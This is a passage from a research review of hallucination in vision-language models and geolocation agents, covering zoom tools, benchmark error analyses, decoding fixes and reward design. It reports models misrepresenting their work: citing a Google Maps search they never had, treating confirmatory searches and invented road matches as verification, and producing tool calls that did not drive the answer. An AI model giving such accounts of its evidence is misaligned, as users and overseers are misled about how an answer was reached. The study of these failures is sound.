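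The result for Qwen2.5-VL doesn't contradict Ge and colleagues' experiments, because Ma and colleagues let the models decide whether and where to zoom, while Ge and colleagues supplied the right region.

### How much of the gain comes from training

The training used about 15,000 questions and rewarded only correct final answers. After training, Qwen2.5-VL answered 63.6% of the test questions correctly without any tool and Qwen3-VL 68.1%, a rise of about 15 points each. When Ma and colleagues repeated the training without the zoom tool, the models reached 64.4% and 67.8%, practically the same. The models therefore learned no more about answering from the first view by practising with a zoom tool than without one. The vision encoder stayed fixed, so they must have learned to make better use of the same visual tokens.

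Ma and colleagues define the tool's effect at a point t in training as the gap

G(t) = accuracy with zoom − accuracy without zoom.

The change in accuracy with zoom since the start of training therefore equals the change in accuracy without zoom plus G(t) − G(0). The researchers add up the size of each part over all of training and divide the tool's part by the total. This gives 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL, and they conclude that general improvement accounts for over 70% of the progress.

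These ratios measure change during training, so they leave out the 8.2 points that zoom gave Qwen3-VL at the start. They also don't show whether a tool's advantage grew or shrank. Qwen3-VL's 0.22 reflects a shrinking advantage from zoom, because its accuracy grew faster without the tool than with it. Nor do the ratios measure what share of a trained model's correct answers depends on the tool.

The gap itself has four parts:

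G = (wrong answers corrected after a zoom) + (wrong answers corrected without one) − (right answers lost after a zoom) − (right answers lost without one),

each as a share of all questions. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right with no tool. With the tool available, it corrects 8 answers after zooming and 2 without zooming, but loses 3 after zooming and 2 without. It ends with 65 right, a gap of 5 points that conceals 15 changed answers.

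For both models, training mainly reduced the losses. The corrections after a zoom levelled off in Qwen2.5-VL and declined in Qwen3-VL. A model that gets more questions right at first sight leaves fewer and harder questions for the tool to correct, so some decline was to be expected. Ma and colleagues checked this by following the questions that each model had failed at the start. Zooming succeeded much more often on those questions as training went on, but its success rate hardly improved on the ones that the model still failed without the tool.

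They also examined Qwen2.5-VL's errors after training. On three of the tests, the model failed 370 questions without the tool, both before and after training, and still got them wrong with the tool available. It never zoomed on 271 of them. Two of the researchers reviewed 100 of those 271 and judged that the model should have zoomed on 82. If that sample is typical, missed zooms account for about 60% of the 370 failures. In another 14% the model cropped the wrong region, and in 10% the crop contained the answer but the model still got it wrong.

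A correct answer after a zoom isn't always due to the zoom, either. Two doctoral students and Gemini 3 Pro judged whether each successful use of the tool made sense to a person, for example because the crop showed the object in question. They agreed that it did in 174 of Qwen3-VL's 187 successes, but in only 52 of Qwen2.5-VL's 82.

Qwen3-VL's 8-point gain is still good evidence that zoom can make claims about what is visible more accurate. But when a study compares a trained model using zoom with an untrained model that has no tool, the gain attributed to zoom will include much of the gain from training. The comparison of SpotAgent's stages on Im2GPS3k has the same flaw.

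### What a closer look can and can't correct

Zoom works best on small text and small objects, as in Ge and colleagues' controlled crops. Ma and colleagues also test mostly such details.

Counting is harder to improve by zooming in. A crop may make each object clearer, but the model still has to combine its counts from different parts of the picture. If it examines the windows of a long building in three overlapping crops, it may count some of them twice. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tests tasks like this, in which a model must look at many parts of an image and keep track of what it finds. Six leading models made 120 attempts at four kinds of counting task and got 13 right, while people got about 95% right. Over all 17 kinds of task, the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6% and people scored 96.1%. Five questions of each kind are too few to rank the models reliably, but the gap between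 models and people is far too large to be chance. The comparison doesn't vary the tools, so it shows how hard these tasks are for models but not how much zoom would help.

Cropping can make relations between objects harder to judge. To tell whether a tram is in front of a bakery or behind it, the model needs to see both, and a close crop of the tram may cut out the bakery. A wider crop would keep both, so the problem is partly the choice of region. Ma and colleagues report accuracy by test, not by type of question, so the size of this effect is unclear.

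Absent objects pose a different problem, because no single region of the picture shows that something is missing. A model asked about the fork can enlarge the space beside the plate, but to rule out a fork it has to check everywhere one could be. It also has to answer that there is no fork, even though the question assumes there is one.

In *PostAlign*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested that willingness on HaloQuest, a question set that includes many false premises. They trained the older model LLaVA-1.5 to mark the region an answer refers to before giving the answer. Human graders accepted 2.0% of its answers to false-premise questions without this step and 9.9% with it. When the researchers added a marker that means the object isn't in the picture, the figure rose to 33.2%. On questions about details that were merely hard to see, marking regions raised the score from 23.5% to 33.9%,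 and the new marker added only another 4.4 points. The model wasn't using a zoom tool, and part of the gain may come from training examples about absent objects. Still, the results suggest that marking regions does little to help a model with false premises unless it can also answer that the object isn't there.

The same study offers a reason. When the researchers removed the 500 photographs the model had described and let it write again, it still produced 89.2% of the false words from its original descriptions. Those words came mostly from the model's expectations about language, so a sharper picture alone might not have removed them.

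### How often the newest models still misread pictures

The best current models rarely get easy visual questions wrong on a single try, but they are less consistent than their single-try scores suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 text and image questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly.

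The questions form 136 families of four close variants. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to answer all four variants correctly and consistently over repeated tries, the top five models averaged 85.8%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the highest score, 92.4%, to GPT-6.2 Astra. A model can count the mugs in a picture correctly but miscount them after someone moves one.

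Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. This is a share of the errors, not the rate at which models misread pictures. It also depends on how many of the questions involve images, and Kelly and colleagues started from questions that at least one of five models had already failed. They also found that longer reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with text and symbols, which is more informative about the value of tools. A zoom tool might help where longer reasoning doesn't, but they left out external tools so that the scores would reflect the models alone.

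Harder pictures produce a similar mix of errors. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on tasks that people solve by intuition. Misperception caused 53%, most often because the model missed a decisive clue or mistook one object or person for another. Another 41% concerned things the picture only implies, such as an earlier event, someone's motive or what is behind an obstacle, none of which a crop can show. Faulty logic caused only 5%. *HumanSightBench* (2026), whose 2,876 questions range from reading text to tracking objects, also found consistent weaknesses on tasks that are easy for people.

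### Reasons for a location, compared with experts' reasons

Errors are harder to count in explanations of where a photograph was taken, because these explanations mix claims about what is visible with inferences. Talreja and colleagues gave such explanations F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. The separate precision and recall figures show that the large and small models fell short of the GeoGuessr experts in different ways.

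| Source of the explanation | Precision | Recall | Right country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 55.1 | 65.4 | 90.0 to 97.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52.2 | 38.2 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 44.1 | 91.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.2 | 47.6 | 77.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 24.0 | 48.3 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 26.8 | 25.2 | 64.4 |
| Text model told the location but shown no image | 27.9 | 20.1 | (given) |

Gemini 3 Pro's precision is only 3 points below the experts', but its recall is 27 points lower, so its main weakness is that it leaves out clues. Models overlooked the yellow and black stripes at the end of a bridge, which point to Panama, and distant snow poles, which suggest a Nordic country. The experts' clues are often small, and Talreja and colleagues suspect that the models lose them when the software shrinks the picture. If so, a zoom tool could help, but the models in this experiment didn't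 have one.

Both small models have lower precision than the baseline, a text model that was given no picture. But the baseline had an advantage because it had the right country, which the small models got wrong about a third of the time.

These figures are not hallucination rates, because a true clue that the expert didn't mention also lowers precision. Talreja and colleagues also tried a judge that could see the photograph, hoping it would catch invented details. Such a judge is a vision-language model and can make visual mistakes of its own. On the models' explanations, its scores differed from human graders' by 24 points on average, compared with about 12.5 for the text-only judge.

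Talreja and colleagues describe the false statements through examples. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a roadside post in a photograph from Czechia as the standard German design. In another, it read Cyrillic letters on a blurred bus stop as the name of a nearby Ukrainian town and wrote that a Google Maps search had confirmed the exact location. The country was right, but the model had no access to Google Maps. Both open and commercial models cited tools they didn't have, as models also did in the FlagEval team's tests.

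### The claim that map retrieval reduces hallucination

*Map-RAG*, an anonymous paper from 2025, makes one of the few direct claims that a lookup tool reduces hallucination in geolocation. In its system, one model turns a photograph into a written list of clues, software uses the list to find candidate places in OpenStreetMap and other databases, and a language model writes ten chains of reasoning about the candidates. A final step weighs the chains and picks a location. According to the abstract, tests with parts of the system removed confirm that map retrieval reduces hallucination.

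The evidence is a measure called step-wise consistency, which is how well the reasoning agrees with map data. It is 89.3% for the full system and 71.2% without retrieval. However, reasoning can agree with a map and still be wrong about the photograph, for example if the system retrieves the map of the wrong town and describes that town's streets accurately. The measure can also miss invented details that a street map doesn't show, such as a palm tree.

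The measure is also close to what the system selects for. The largest part of the score it uses to choose among chains of reasoning is the overlap between the reasoning and the map's attributes, so the chosen chains will naturally tend to agree with the map. Testing the claim would require checking the statements against the photographs.

Huang (2026) reviews 116 works in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* and draws the same distinction for text. If a retrieved passage contains a wrong date, making the model rely more on the passage makes its answer more faithful to the source but less accurate. Huang recommends including tests in which the supplied passage is wrong, but *Map-RAG* reports none.

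There are also reasons to doubt the paper's numbers. The abstract names three datasets, CVUSA, VIGOR and MSLS, but the main results table covers IM2GPS, YFCC100M-Geo and Mapillary. The paper skips significance tests on the grounds that the outputs were deterministic, although its method draws ten random samples for every photograph. A checklist at the end attributes the hypotheses, experimental design, data analysis and writing to AI. It adds that AI can't independently verify the execution of experiments, and the paper doesn't make clear whether anyone ran them.

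*Map-RAG* was an anonymous submission to Agents4Science 2025, a conference where AI systems do much of the research and also act as reviewers. It is not among the 48 accepted papers listed on the conference's *Conference Recording* page, and it doesn't appear to have been published elsewhere. The claim may still be true, since a map can show that a guess is wrong, but this paper provides almost no evidence for it.

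### Reducing hallucination without tools

If many false words come from a model's expectations about language, a developer can try to suppress those expectations directly. Huang separates methods that give a model new evidence, such as search, from methods that change how it uses the evidence it already has. Qin and colleagues developed SIRA, a method of the second kind, and they ask in their paper's title whether external tools are necessary.

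A language model processes its input through a stack of layers and then gives every possible next token a score. SIRA runs the early layers once and then splits the process in two. One branch continues normally. The other can no longer consult the visual tokens, so its scores depend more on what usually follows in text. SIRA combines the two scores for each token v:

z(v) = (1 + α) · z_full(v) − α · z_blocked(v),

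where α sets the strength of the correction. Qin and colleagues got the best results with α = 0.5.

Suppose a model is describing a table and has written "a plate, a knife and a". The picture shows a cup but no fork. The normal branch gives "fork" a score of 5.0 and "cup" 4.8, so the model would write "fork". In the blocked branch, "fork" still gets 4.9 because the preceding words make it likely, but "cup" falls to 3.2. The combined scores are 1.5 × 5.0 − 0.5 × 4.9 = 5.05 for "fork" and 1.5 × 4.8 − 0.5 × 3.2 = 5.6 for "cup", so the model writes "cup".

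On POPE, SIRA raised average accuracy by 5.4 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 4.9 for LLaVA-1.5. On the photo set described earlier, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on adversarial questions rose from 78.8% to 84.3%. The gains appeared in every setting, so they are probably not due to chance. They also didn't come from answering "no" more often, since LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" more often with SIRA on two of the adversarial sets and was still more accurate.

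For descriptions, Qin and colleagues compared SIRA with similar earlier methods, such as VCD, which contrasts the model's scores for the real picture with its scores for a distorted copy, and DoLa, which contrasts later layers with earlier ones.

| Qwen2.5-VL with | Long descriptions with an absent object (CHAIRₛ) | Descriptions with a hallucination (AMBER) | Coverage (AMBER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 35.5 | 23.6 | 47.2 |
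| DoLa | 35.9 | 25.1 | 46.8 |
| OPERA | 32.9 | 21.6 | 46.2 |
| VCD | 33.9 | 20.5 | 45.9 |
| SIRA | 31.2 | 20.2 | 47.8 |

On AMBER, VCD removes nearly as many hallucinations as SIRA, but unlike SIRA it also makes the descriptions cover less of the picture. SIRA has only a modest effect on Qwen2.5-VL, which still mentions an absent object in almost a third of its long descriptions. Chance could account for part of the 4.3-point fall in its CHAIR score, because the test used 500 photographs, which gives a difference between two such scores a standard error of up to 3 points. LLaVA-1.5 benefited more, and the share of its AMBER descriptions with a hallucination fell from 33.7% to 21.6%.

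These results and the zoom results come from different tests, so they can't show which approach works better, even though both include Qwen2.5-VL. The two approaches also address different failures. SIRA makes a model less likely to report a fork that isn't there because forks usually appear with knives, an error that zooming in often doesn't fix. It can't recover letters lost in the first view or find out when a shop closed. It can also leave a misperception uncorrected. In one of Qin and colleagues' examples, SIRA removed an object that wasn't in the picture, but the description still called a shadowed road "black-and-white".

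SIRA needs no retraining, but with the second branch each token takes about one and a half times as much computation to produce. It also needs access to the model's internal layers, so developers can apply it to an open model such as Qwen2.5-VL but not to a commercial model they can use only through its public interface. Both tested models are small and have several successors, and Qin and colleagues don't report results for larger or newer ones.

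## What the agents' recorded steps show

An agent's recorded steps can show where in a run a mistake arose, while a score shows only how often the model is wrong. Strong models often retrieve much of the relevant evidence and still answer wrongly, while weak models mostly fail to find it. In some runs, the model also made searches that were unlikely to contradict its guess, or cropped the image with no effect on the answer.

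### Evidence retrieved before a wrong answer

Geng and colleagues had experts write a step-by-step solution to every question in GeoBrowse. Level 2 questions start from a photograph and continue through a chain of facts. For these, the researchers turned each solution into about ten milestones. A milestone is a visual clue or searchable name that the solution depends on, such as Emperor Taishō in the question about Japan's consumption tax. A run hits a milestone if that clue or name appears in a tool's output.

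| Model | Milestones hit, right answers | Milestones hit, wrong answers | Tool calls, right answers | Tool calls, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78% | 57% | 12.2 | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 59% | 12.8 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 61% | 29% | 10.7 | 12.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42% | 15% | 8.6 | 9.6 |

Even when GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered wrongly, their tools had returned well over half of the milestones. Geng and colleagues conclude that these models usually fail late, when they combine evidence, choose between candidates or verify an answer. The two Qwen models fail earlier. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered only a handful of questions correctly, so its figures for right answers come from a very small sample.

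A model will naturally search more when a question is hard, so the extra tool calls in wrong runs don't show that searching did harm. The 57% may also be less impressive than it sounds, because Geng and colleagues built the questions so that each fact leads to the next, and one missing link can block the answer. GPT-5's wrong runs missed about four in ten milestones and its right runs about two in ten, so some of the wrong runs may have stopped partway along the chain. The measure also counts a name in the search results even if the model ignored it, but not a clue the model recognised in the photograph without a tool.

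### Six types of error

Geng and colleagues then gave each wrong level 2 run one of six labels. The table shows the percentage of each model's wrong runs that received each label.

| Error | What goes wrong | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and grounding | The model misses the key clues or can't turn them into something searchable | 7.0 | 6.1 | 28.4 | 41.4 |
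| Retrieval and querying | Its queries are vague, overlong or misspelt, or it picks the wrong tool | 16.9 | 15.0 | 30.0 | 32.5 |
| Evidence selection | It finds several candidates, such as towns with the same name, and follows the wrong one | 16.2 | 16.8 | 14.3 | 9.7 |
| Verification | It relies on a search extract or one weak source | 13.3 | 14.9 | 7.9 | 5.2 |
| Ordering and budgeting | It spends its calls on unproductive steps or stops too early | 8.4 | 7.5 | 10.3 | 7.6 |
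| Synthesis and final decision | It finds many milestones but fails to combine them or resolve conflicts | 38.2 | 39.7 | 9.1 | 3.6 |

Synthesis is by far the most common error for the two strong models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It accounts for 38% of GPT-5's errors, or about 27 of the roughly 70 questions it got wrong out of 101. Selection, verification and synthesis together account for 68% of GPT-5's errors and 71% of Gemini 3 Pro's, but only 19% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. Perception and querying account for 74% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors.

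The labelling procedure affects these shares. Annotators considered the labels in the order of the table and chose synthesis only when no other fitted, so a run with a fault they overlooked could be counted as a synthesis error. On the other hand, a run that failed at both selection and synthesis counts only as a selection error. The milestone figures aren't an independent check, because the definitions of the labels partly depend on them. Still, Xiao and Yu's experiment with fictional events shows more directly that a model can open a document containing the right answer and then give the wrong one.

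### How the first guess shapes the rest of a run

*GeoAgent* (Mukherjee, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tracks models' guesses from step to step at 1,200 Street View locations in 100 cities. At each step, the model sees the current view and writes down its observations, its reasoning, a current guess and its next action. Its eight possible actions let it turn or tilt the camera, move forward, return to the start or submit its final guess. Software geocodes every guess, so the researchers can measure the error at each step.

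The median first guess was 847 km from the true location in rounds that ended with the right city, and 2,341 km away in rounds that ended with the wrong one. When the final city was wrong, further exploration had brought most models little closer. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that exploration refines reasonable guesses but rarely corrects bad ones, and suggest confirmation bias as the reason.

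The difference is large, but it could have causes other than confirmation bias. A hard location can produce a bad first guess and a bad last guess even if the model uses every new view without bias. Sorting the rounds by outcome also creates part of the pattern, since a round that starts far away and ends in the right city must have improved. The model did recover from some bad first guesses, as a quarter of the successful rounds began with a guess more than 1,892 km off.

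Mukherjee and colleagues also tested how the models' choice of actions affected their guesses. In a random-walk control, software chose the actions at random, while the model saw the views and made the guesses. In another condition, the model received four views from the starting point in a single picture and couldn't explore. The table gives the mean error in kilometres.

| Model | Four fixed views | Random actions | Own actions, limit of eight | Own actions, no limit |
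|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 777 | 1,581 | 900 | 1,136 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 1,447 | 1,565 | 1,099 | 1,229 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2,669 | 2,205 | 1,689 | 1,611 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1,586 | 2,783 | 1,779 | 3,137 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2,952 | 3,260 | 2,181 | 3,162 |
| Geo-R1 7B | 2,350 | 2,405 | 2,549 | 2,847 |

The five general-purpose models were all 466 to 1,079 km more accurate with their own actions than with random ones. Random actions are a weak baseline because they can point the camera at the sky or keep returning it to the start. GPT-5 Mini and Llama 4 Scout had smaller mean errors with the four fixed views than when they explored. Geo-R1, a small model trained for geospatial reasoning, produced an invalid action in 87% of its turns and never managed to explore.

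GPT-5 Mini's median error, however, fell from 233 km with the fixed views to 182 km with exploration. Exploring therefore improved its typical guess but made its large errors larger or more frequent, which fits the idea that exploration helps mainly when the model is already close.

When the action limit was removed, five of the six mean errors rose, although this condition also added a prompt, from the sixth action on, to reconsider the exploration before continuing. Llama 4 Scout went from 7.6 to 23.0 actions per round, and its mean error rose by 76%. It named the right city more often, in 20.7% of rounds instead of 14.7%, so the extra steps helped in some places, but it made much larger errors in others. In GeoGuesser Bench, by contrast, a higher limit raised most scores because many agents had been running out of steps before they answered. Mukherjee and colleagues' software takes the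 current guess when the limit is reached, so a model that runs out of steps still gives an answer.

The models' written reasons suggest another cause of failure, as they often described a scene correctly but drew the wrong conclusion from it. They placed 23% of the Thai locations in Vietnam and 18% of the Vietnamese ones in Thailand, citing tropical vegetation, weathered infrastructure and motorcycle traffic. These clues are in the picture but fit both countries. For the countries that models misidentified most often, including Mozambique at 67%, their reasoning contained no vocabulary specific to the country. Either the views had no distinctive features or the models didn't recognise them.

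### Three categories of failure in GeoGuesser Bench

Mao and colleagues sorted 865 failed episodes by four models into three overlapping categories. In vision failures, the model misreads the scene or misapplies background knowledge. For example, when asked which street it was on, GPT-5.2 answered "Las Vegas Boulevard South" based on the skyline and roadside businesses, without looking for a sign. In navigational reasoning failures, the model chooses a poor route, loses track of an object or fails to change its plan. Qwen3.5-397B overlooked blue signage and crosswalks that suggested a street sign nearby. In tool-use failures, the model makes an invalid call or misunderstands what a tool does. Qwen3.5-122B declined one task, saying it could take street views but couldn't analyse them.

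Faulty navigational reasoning was the most common problem, appearing in 60% to 80% of failed episodes on every task. Vision errors appeared in 14% to 15% of failed episodes on the coordinate tasks, and in 33% to 35% on the tasks that involved naming a place or finding an object. Tool-use errors appeared in no more than about 15% of failed episodes on any task.

These figures don't show that models seldom make false statements about what they see, because Mao and colleagues count a missing answer as a failure. Their score tables imply that about 271 of the 362 failed coordinate episodes produced no usable answer. Getting lost or running out of steps is a different problem from confidently stating a wrong location. The paper also describes the labelling in two ways. According to the main text, people labelled 160 episodes and language models labelled the other 705, but according to an appendix,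 five people labelled all 865.

Larger models can have more failures of some kinds. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the 397-billion-parameter model had fewer tool-use failures than the 122-billion-parameter model (21 versus 48) but more vision failures (127 versus 36). Mao and colleagues suggest that the larger model's longer episodes filled its context with redundant images. A model that gives up early also has fewer chances to misread something.

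### SpotAgent's searches, step by step

Judging whether a particular search could have changed the model's answer requires a close reading of the steps, because error categories don't show this. Jia and colleagues publish several of SpotAgent's runs in enough detail for such a reading.

The tools worked well together in tracing the football photograph to Wrexham. The model took the colours of the striped shirt from the picture, and its search found a place it hadn't already assumed. Jia and colleagues report no comparison with other pictures of the match, which would have ruled out another club in similar shirts.

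For the parade photograph, the model listed large animal floats and a Disney-style event. Nothing on its list favoured the park in California over those in Florida, Paris or Tokyo. It still searched for "Disneyland Resort parade animals" and found the resort's entertainment page and a review site, which both mention animal floats. The model wrote that the visual evidence "aligns perfectly with the search data" and geocoded the resort.

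The location was right, and the untrained model without tools had answered Paris. But a search for animal floats at Disneyland Paris would probably have returned an equally good match. The model may have recognised the Californian park from training without saying so, in which case the search played no part in choosing the answer. One result named Mickey's Soundsational Parade, so the model could have run a better test by looking for a description of that parade's floats and comparing it with the photograph.

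The model made a similar search for a photograph of a palace roof in Beijing. It zoomed in on the roof ridge, found a row of animal figures and dragons, and wrote that it needed to check whether such ornaments were unique to the Forbidden City. This was a good question, but the model then searched for "Forbidden City roof ornament dragon statue", which was likely to return pages about the Forbidden City whether or not other imperial buildings have the same ornaments. The results were a stock-photo page and a travel guide. Neither extract addressed whether the ornaments were unique, but the model treated them as strong evidence. Its answer was 0.28 km from the true location, compared with 1.98 km for the untrained model, so the run earned a good distance score even though the search hadn't answered the model's question.

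In the training example that ends at Wangfujing, Beijing is a guess from the start. The first description of the picture calls the yellow bus consistent with Beijing's fleet in the 2000s, although the stated conclusion is only "China". The fragment "P1.CN" supports China but not any particular city. A search then confirms that Beijing had yellow buses, but not that other Chinese cities lacked them. Finally, the model's stated plan is to look up major commercial districts in Beijing, and it searches for the coordinates of one. Although this step looks like a lookup, the model is choosing at random from the well-known districts.

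One example can't show how many of the 6,000 training runs have the same fault, but a guess at a city centre can easily pass Jia and colleagues' filter.

In the Zürich photograph, the agent saw a prominent British Airways aircraft and guessed London Heathrow, about 790 km away. The livery is evidence for Heathrow, the airline's main hub, but British Airways aircraft also stand at many other airports. The runway layout and surroundings could have corrected the guess. Instead, according to Jia and colleagues, the agent hallucinated a match between the roads and water in the picture and those around Heathrow, which made a plausible guess look verified. The answer still counts as correct at the 2,500 km threshold.

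Jia and colleagues chose these runs as illustrations, so they can't show how often SpotAgent searches well or badly. But they show that the evidence can be very weak even when the answer is correct and the tool call succeeds.

### Crops that don't affect the answer

A trajectory may show a model enlarging a sign and then naming a street, which suggests that the enlarged sign produced the answer. Researchers have tested this inference for zoom tools, mostly on questions about small visual details.

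*CodeV* (2025) uses GPT-4o to judge whether each crop clearly shows any of the objects mentioned in the question. A run counts as faithful if at least one of its crops does, and the score is the percentage of runs with correct answers that are faithful. *FaithEyes* (2026) cites work by Hou and colleagues finding that only about half of correct answers came with a crop that showed the target.

Ma and colleagues' judges found most successful zooms sensible, but they looked only at cases where the tool had apparently helped. The measure in *CodeV* covers every correct answer, including those the model could have given from the first view. Gemini and the human annotators also saw the correct answer when they judged, which may have made it easier for them to connect the crop to the response.

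A crop can show the right object and still have no influence. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) treats this as a question of cause and effect. The answer may come directly from the original image and question, or from the returned crop. It may also come from the act of requesting a crop, whatever the crop shows. To separate these routes, the researchers intervene on the returned image. In simplified form, the effect of the crop is

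E = P(right | request, real crop) − P(right | request, substituted crop).

The study finds that in many runs with tools, the returned image doesn't cause the answer, even when overall accuracy suggests that the tool is effective. For example, a model might zoom on 100 questions and get 80 right. If it still gets 76 right when software replaces every crop with an uninformative one, the crops account for only 4 correct answers.

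*Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (2026) proposes that a tool call can work as a "thought primitive", a structured piece of text that helps the model largely regardless of what the tool returns. To request a crop of a shop sign, the model has to name the sign and give its position. Writing this down may help it make better use of the visual tokens it already has, much as writing out an intermediate sum can help with arithmetic. The study's training experiments, which vary whether the tool returns pixels, support this explanation.

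Crops can still help. Ge and colleagues showed in controlled experiments that enlarging the right region can correct a wrong answer, but they had selected questions on which zooming helped and supplied the region themselves. In ordinary tests, a model can often answer without the crop, and it may crop the wrong place.

A model that ignores its crop can still answer correctly, but its recorded steps then explain the answer poorly. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) argues that visible zooming is better in one respect than training a model to do without it, because the crop shows which region the answer is based on. This is true only if changing the region would change the answer. Researchers could test web search the same way, by replacing a retrieved page with one that names another city and checking whether the model changes its answer.

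### Rewarding evidence as well as answers

Under an outcome reward, a correct answer earns the same score whether the model zoomed in on the right sign, zoomed in on a wall or didn't zoom at all. *FaithEyes* identifies this as one reason models make useless tool calls. Another is that nothing in a returned image indicates whether it is relevant, so the model isn't prompted to check. *FaithEyes* therefore adds a step in which the system verifies its own crops. *CodeV* uses a training method called tool-aware policy optimization, which supervises tool use as well as the answer.

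*Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* keeps the outcome reward but selects questions by how much zoomed evidence helps. To take invented figures, if a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time without a crop and 95% with the right one, finding that crop barely raises its expected reward. If the figures are 20% and 80%, the model must usually find the right region to earn the reward. Choosing questions of the second kind can therefore encourage careful zooming without a separate reward for it.

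Other systems reward the explanation directly. *Locatability-Guided Adaptive Reasoning for Image Geo-Localization with Vision-Language Models* trains Geo-ADAPT, a model without tools, by rewarding it for mentioning things that an object detector finds in the picture and that also appear in a reference explanation. The researchers removed this reward and the reward for the right location, one at a time, to see what each contributed.

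| Geo-ADAPT | Im2GPS3k, 1 km | 25 km | 200 km | 750 km | 2,500 km | Own test, right city | Own test, right country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rewards | 17.9 | 45.3 | 62.6 | 77.9 | 89.5 | 55.8 | 89.2 |
| No grounding reward | 17.4 | 43.7 | 60.8 | 76.8 | 89.0 | 53.9 | 87.8 |
| No location reward | 15.3 | 40.4 | 58.9 | 75.7 | 87.9 | 51.4 | 86.3 |

The grounding reward adds 0.5 to 1.8 points on Im2GPS3k, differences that could each be chance. On the researchers' own test of about 7,650 images, the gains of 1.9 points for cities and 1.4 for countries are more than twice their standard errors. So rewarding visible evidence probably makes the predicted locations slightly more accurate. The researchers also conclude that it helps reduce hallucination, but this comparison doesn't measure false statements in the explanations. The second stage of training rewards only location, so the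 explanations could become less grounded, although a penalty discourages the model from straying too far from the first-stage model.

The researchers also added clues from similar photographs to some of Geo-ADAPT's training explanations, after filtering them. They ran the object detector on each reasoning step and marked the step as an implicit clue, such as an architectural style, if the detector's confidence was below 0.3. They removed explicit clues, such as the wording of a sign, and kept an implicit one only if it applied to at least two of three similar images. This should keep the wording of a sign in one photograph out of the explanation of another. But the filter doesn't test whether a clue justifies the conclusion drawn from it, which was the problem in the Wangfujing example.

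*HoloGeo* (2026) aims to reduce landmark bias, in which one prominent feature dominates the answer, as the aircraft did at Zürich. It uses one reward to encourage the model to tie its claims to regions of the image, and another to favour consistent reasoning from several pieces of evidence to a location. But consistent reasoning can still be wrong, as in the Heathrow run, where the invented roads and water agreed with the airline. A judge would have to compare the claimed match with the photograph and a map to see the problem.

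For web search, *REVERSE* rewards the agent for recognising which results are useful. After each search, the agent marks the results, and the software compares its marks with reference labels using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

where TP and TN are the useful and useless results it marked correctly, FP is the number of useless results it marked as useful, and FN is the number of useful ones it missed. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

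Suppose a search returns ten pages and two are useful. An agent that marks none of them as useful is right about eight pages, but it hasn't distinguished the useful pages from the rest, and by convention its MCC is 0. An agent that marks three pages, including both useful ones, scores 14 / √336, or about 0.76. The reward therefore encourages the agent to distinguish between pages instead of accepting or rejecting all of them.

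The rewards for tool use raised accuracy within 25 km by about three points in a shorter training run. This makes *REVERSE* the best evidence here that training a model to handle tool results can improve its answers. The comparison adds the reward for marking pages and the rewards for carrying out tool calls properly at the same time, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. An agent can also mark a page correctly and still ignore it when choosing a location, the kind of failure Geng and colleagues found most often in GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

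## Confidence, guessing and declining to answer

When an agent's tools find nothing useful, it can still avoid a false statement by declining to answer or saying how unsure it is. The usual tests and training methods do little to reward either. Search may also worsen overconfidence. In one experiment, it made a small model more accurate but also more confident in its remaining wrong answers.

### Why guessing pays

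Jia and colleagues require SpotAgent to give coordinates, so it can't decline to answer. This rule can hide a model's uncertainty from anyone who reads only the final answer. For their parade photograph, the untrained model without tools wrote that nothing in the picture identified a precise location and that it would have to make an educated guess. It then assumed Disneyland Paris "for the sake of providing an answer" and wrongly gave the coordinates of central Paris to four decimal places.

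SpotAgent's training didn't teach it to decline either. The model imitated only runs that ended close to the true location, so it saw no examples of justified doubt. In the reinforcement learning stage, an answer without readable coordinates earned zero, the same as an answer on the wrong continent.

Suppose the model gives eight answers for the same photograph. One guess earns a reward of 0.5, six guesses miss completely, and one answer is "unknown". Relative to the group's average, the good guess scores about +2.6 and each of the other seven answers about −0.4, so training would discourage "unknown" exactly as much as each of the six wrong guesses.

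GeoGuesser Bench lets a model decline to answer, but declining scores zero and any guess scores more. Mao and colleagues tell the models this in advance. On the questions that ask for a place name, a hedged answer such as "Kenya or Uganda" counts as wrong even when the correct answer is Kenya.

### The confidence at which declining pays

Suppose a model thinks there is a 20% chance that a street is in Lyon, and that otherwise it is about 5,000 km away. Under GeoGuesser Bench's formula, the right place earns 5,000 points and an error of 5,000 km earns about 175. The expected score for answering Lyon is

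0.2 × 5,000 + 0.8 × 175 = 1,140 points,

compared with zero for declining. Even a point chosen at random on the globe would earn about 130 points on average.

Now suppose the test subtracts L points for a wrong answer. If p is the probability that Lyon is right, the expected score becomes 5,000p + (175 − L)(1 − p), and guessing is better than declining only if

p > (L − 175) / (L + 4,825).

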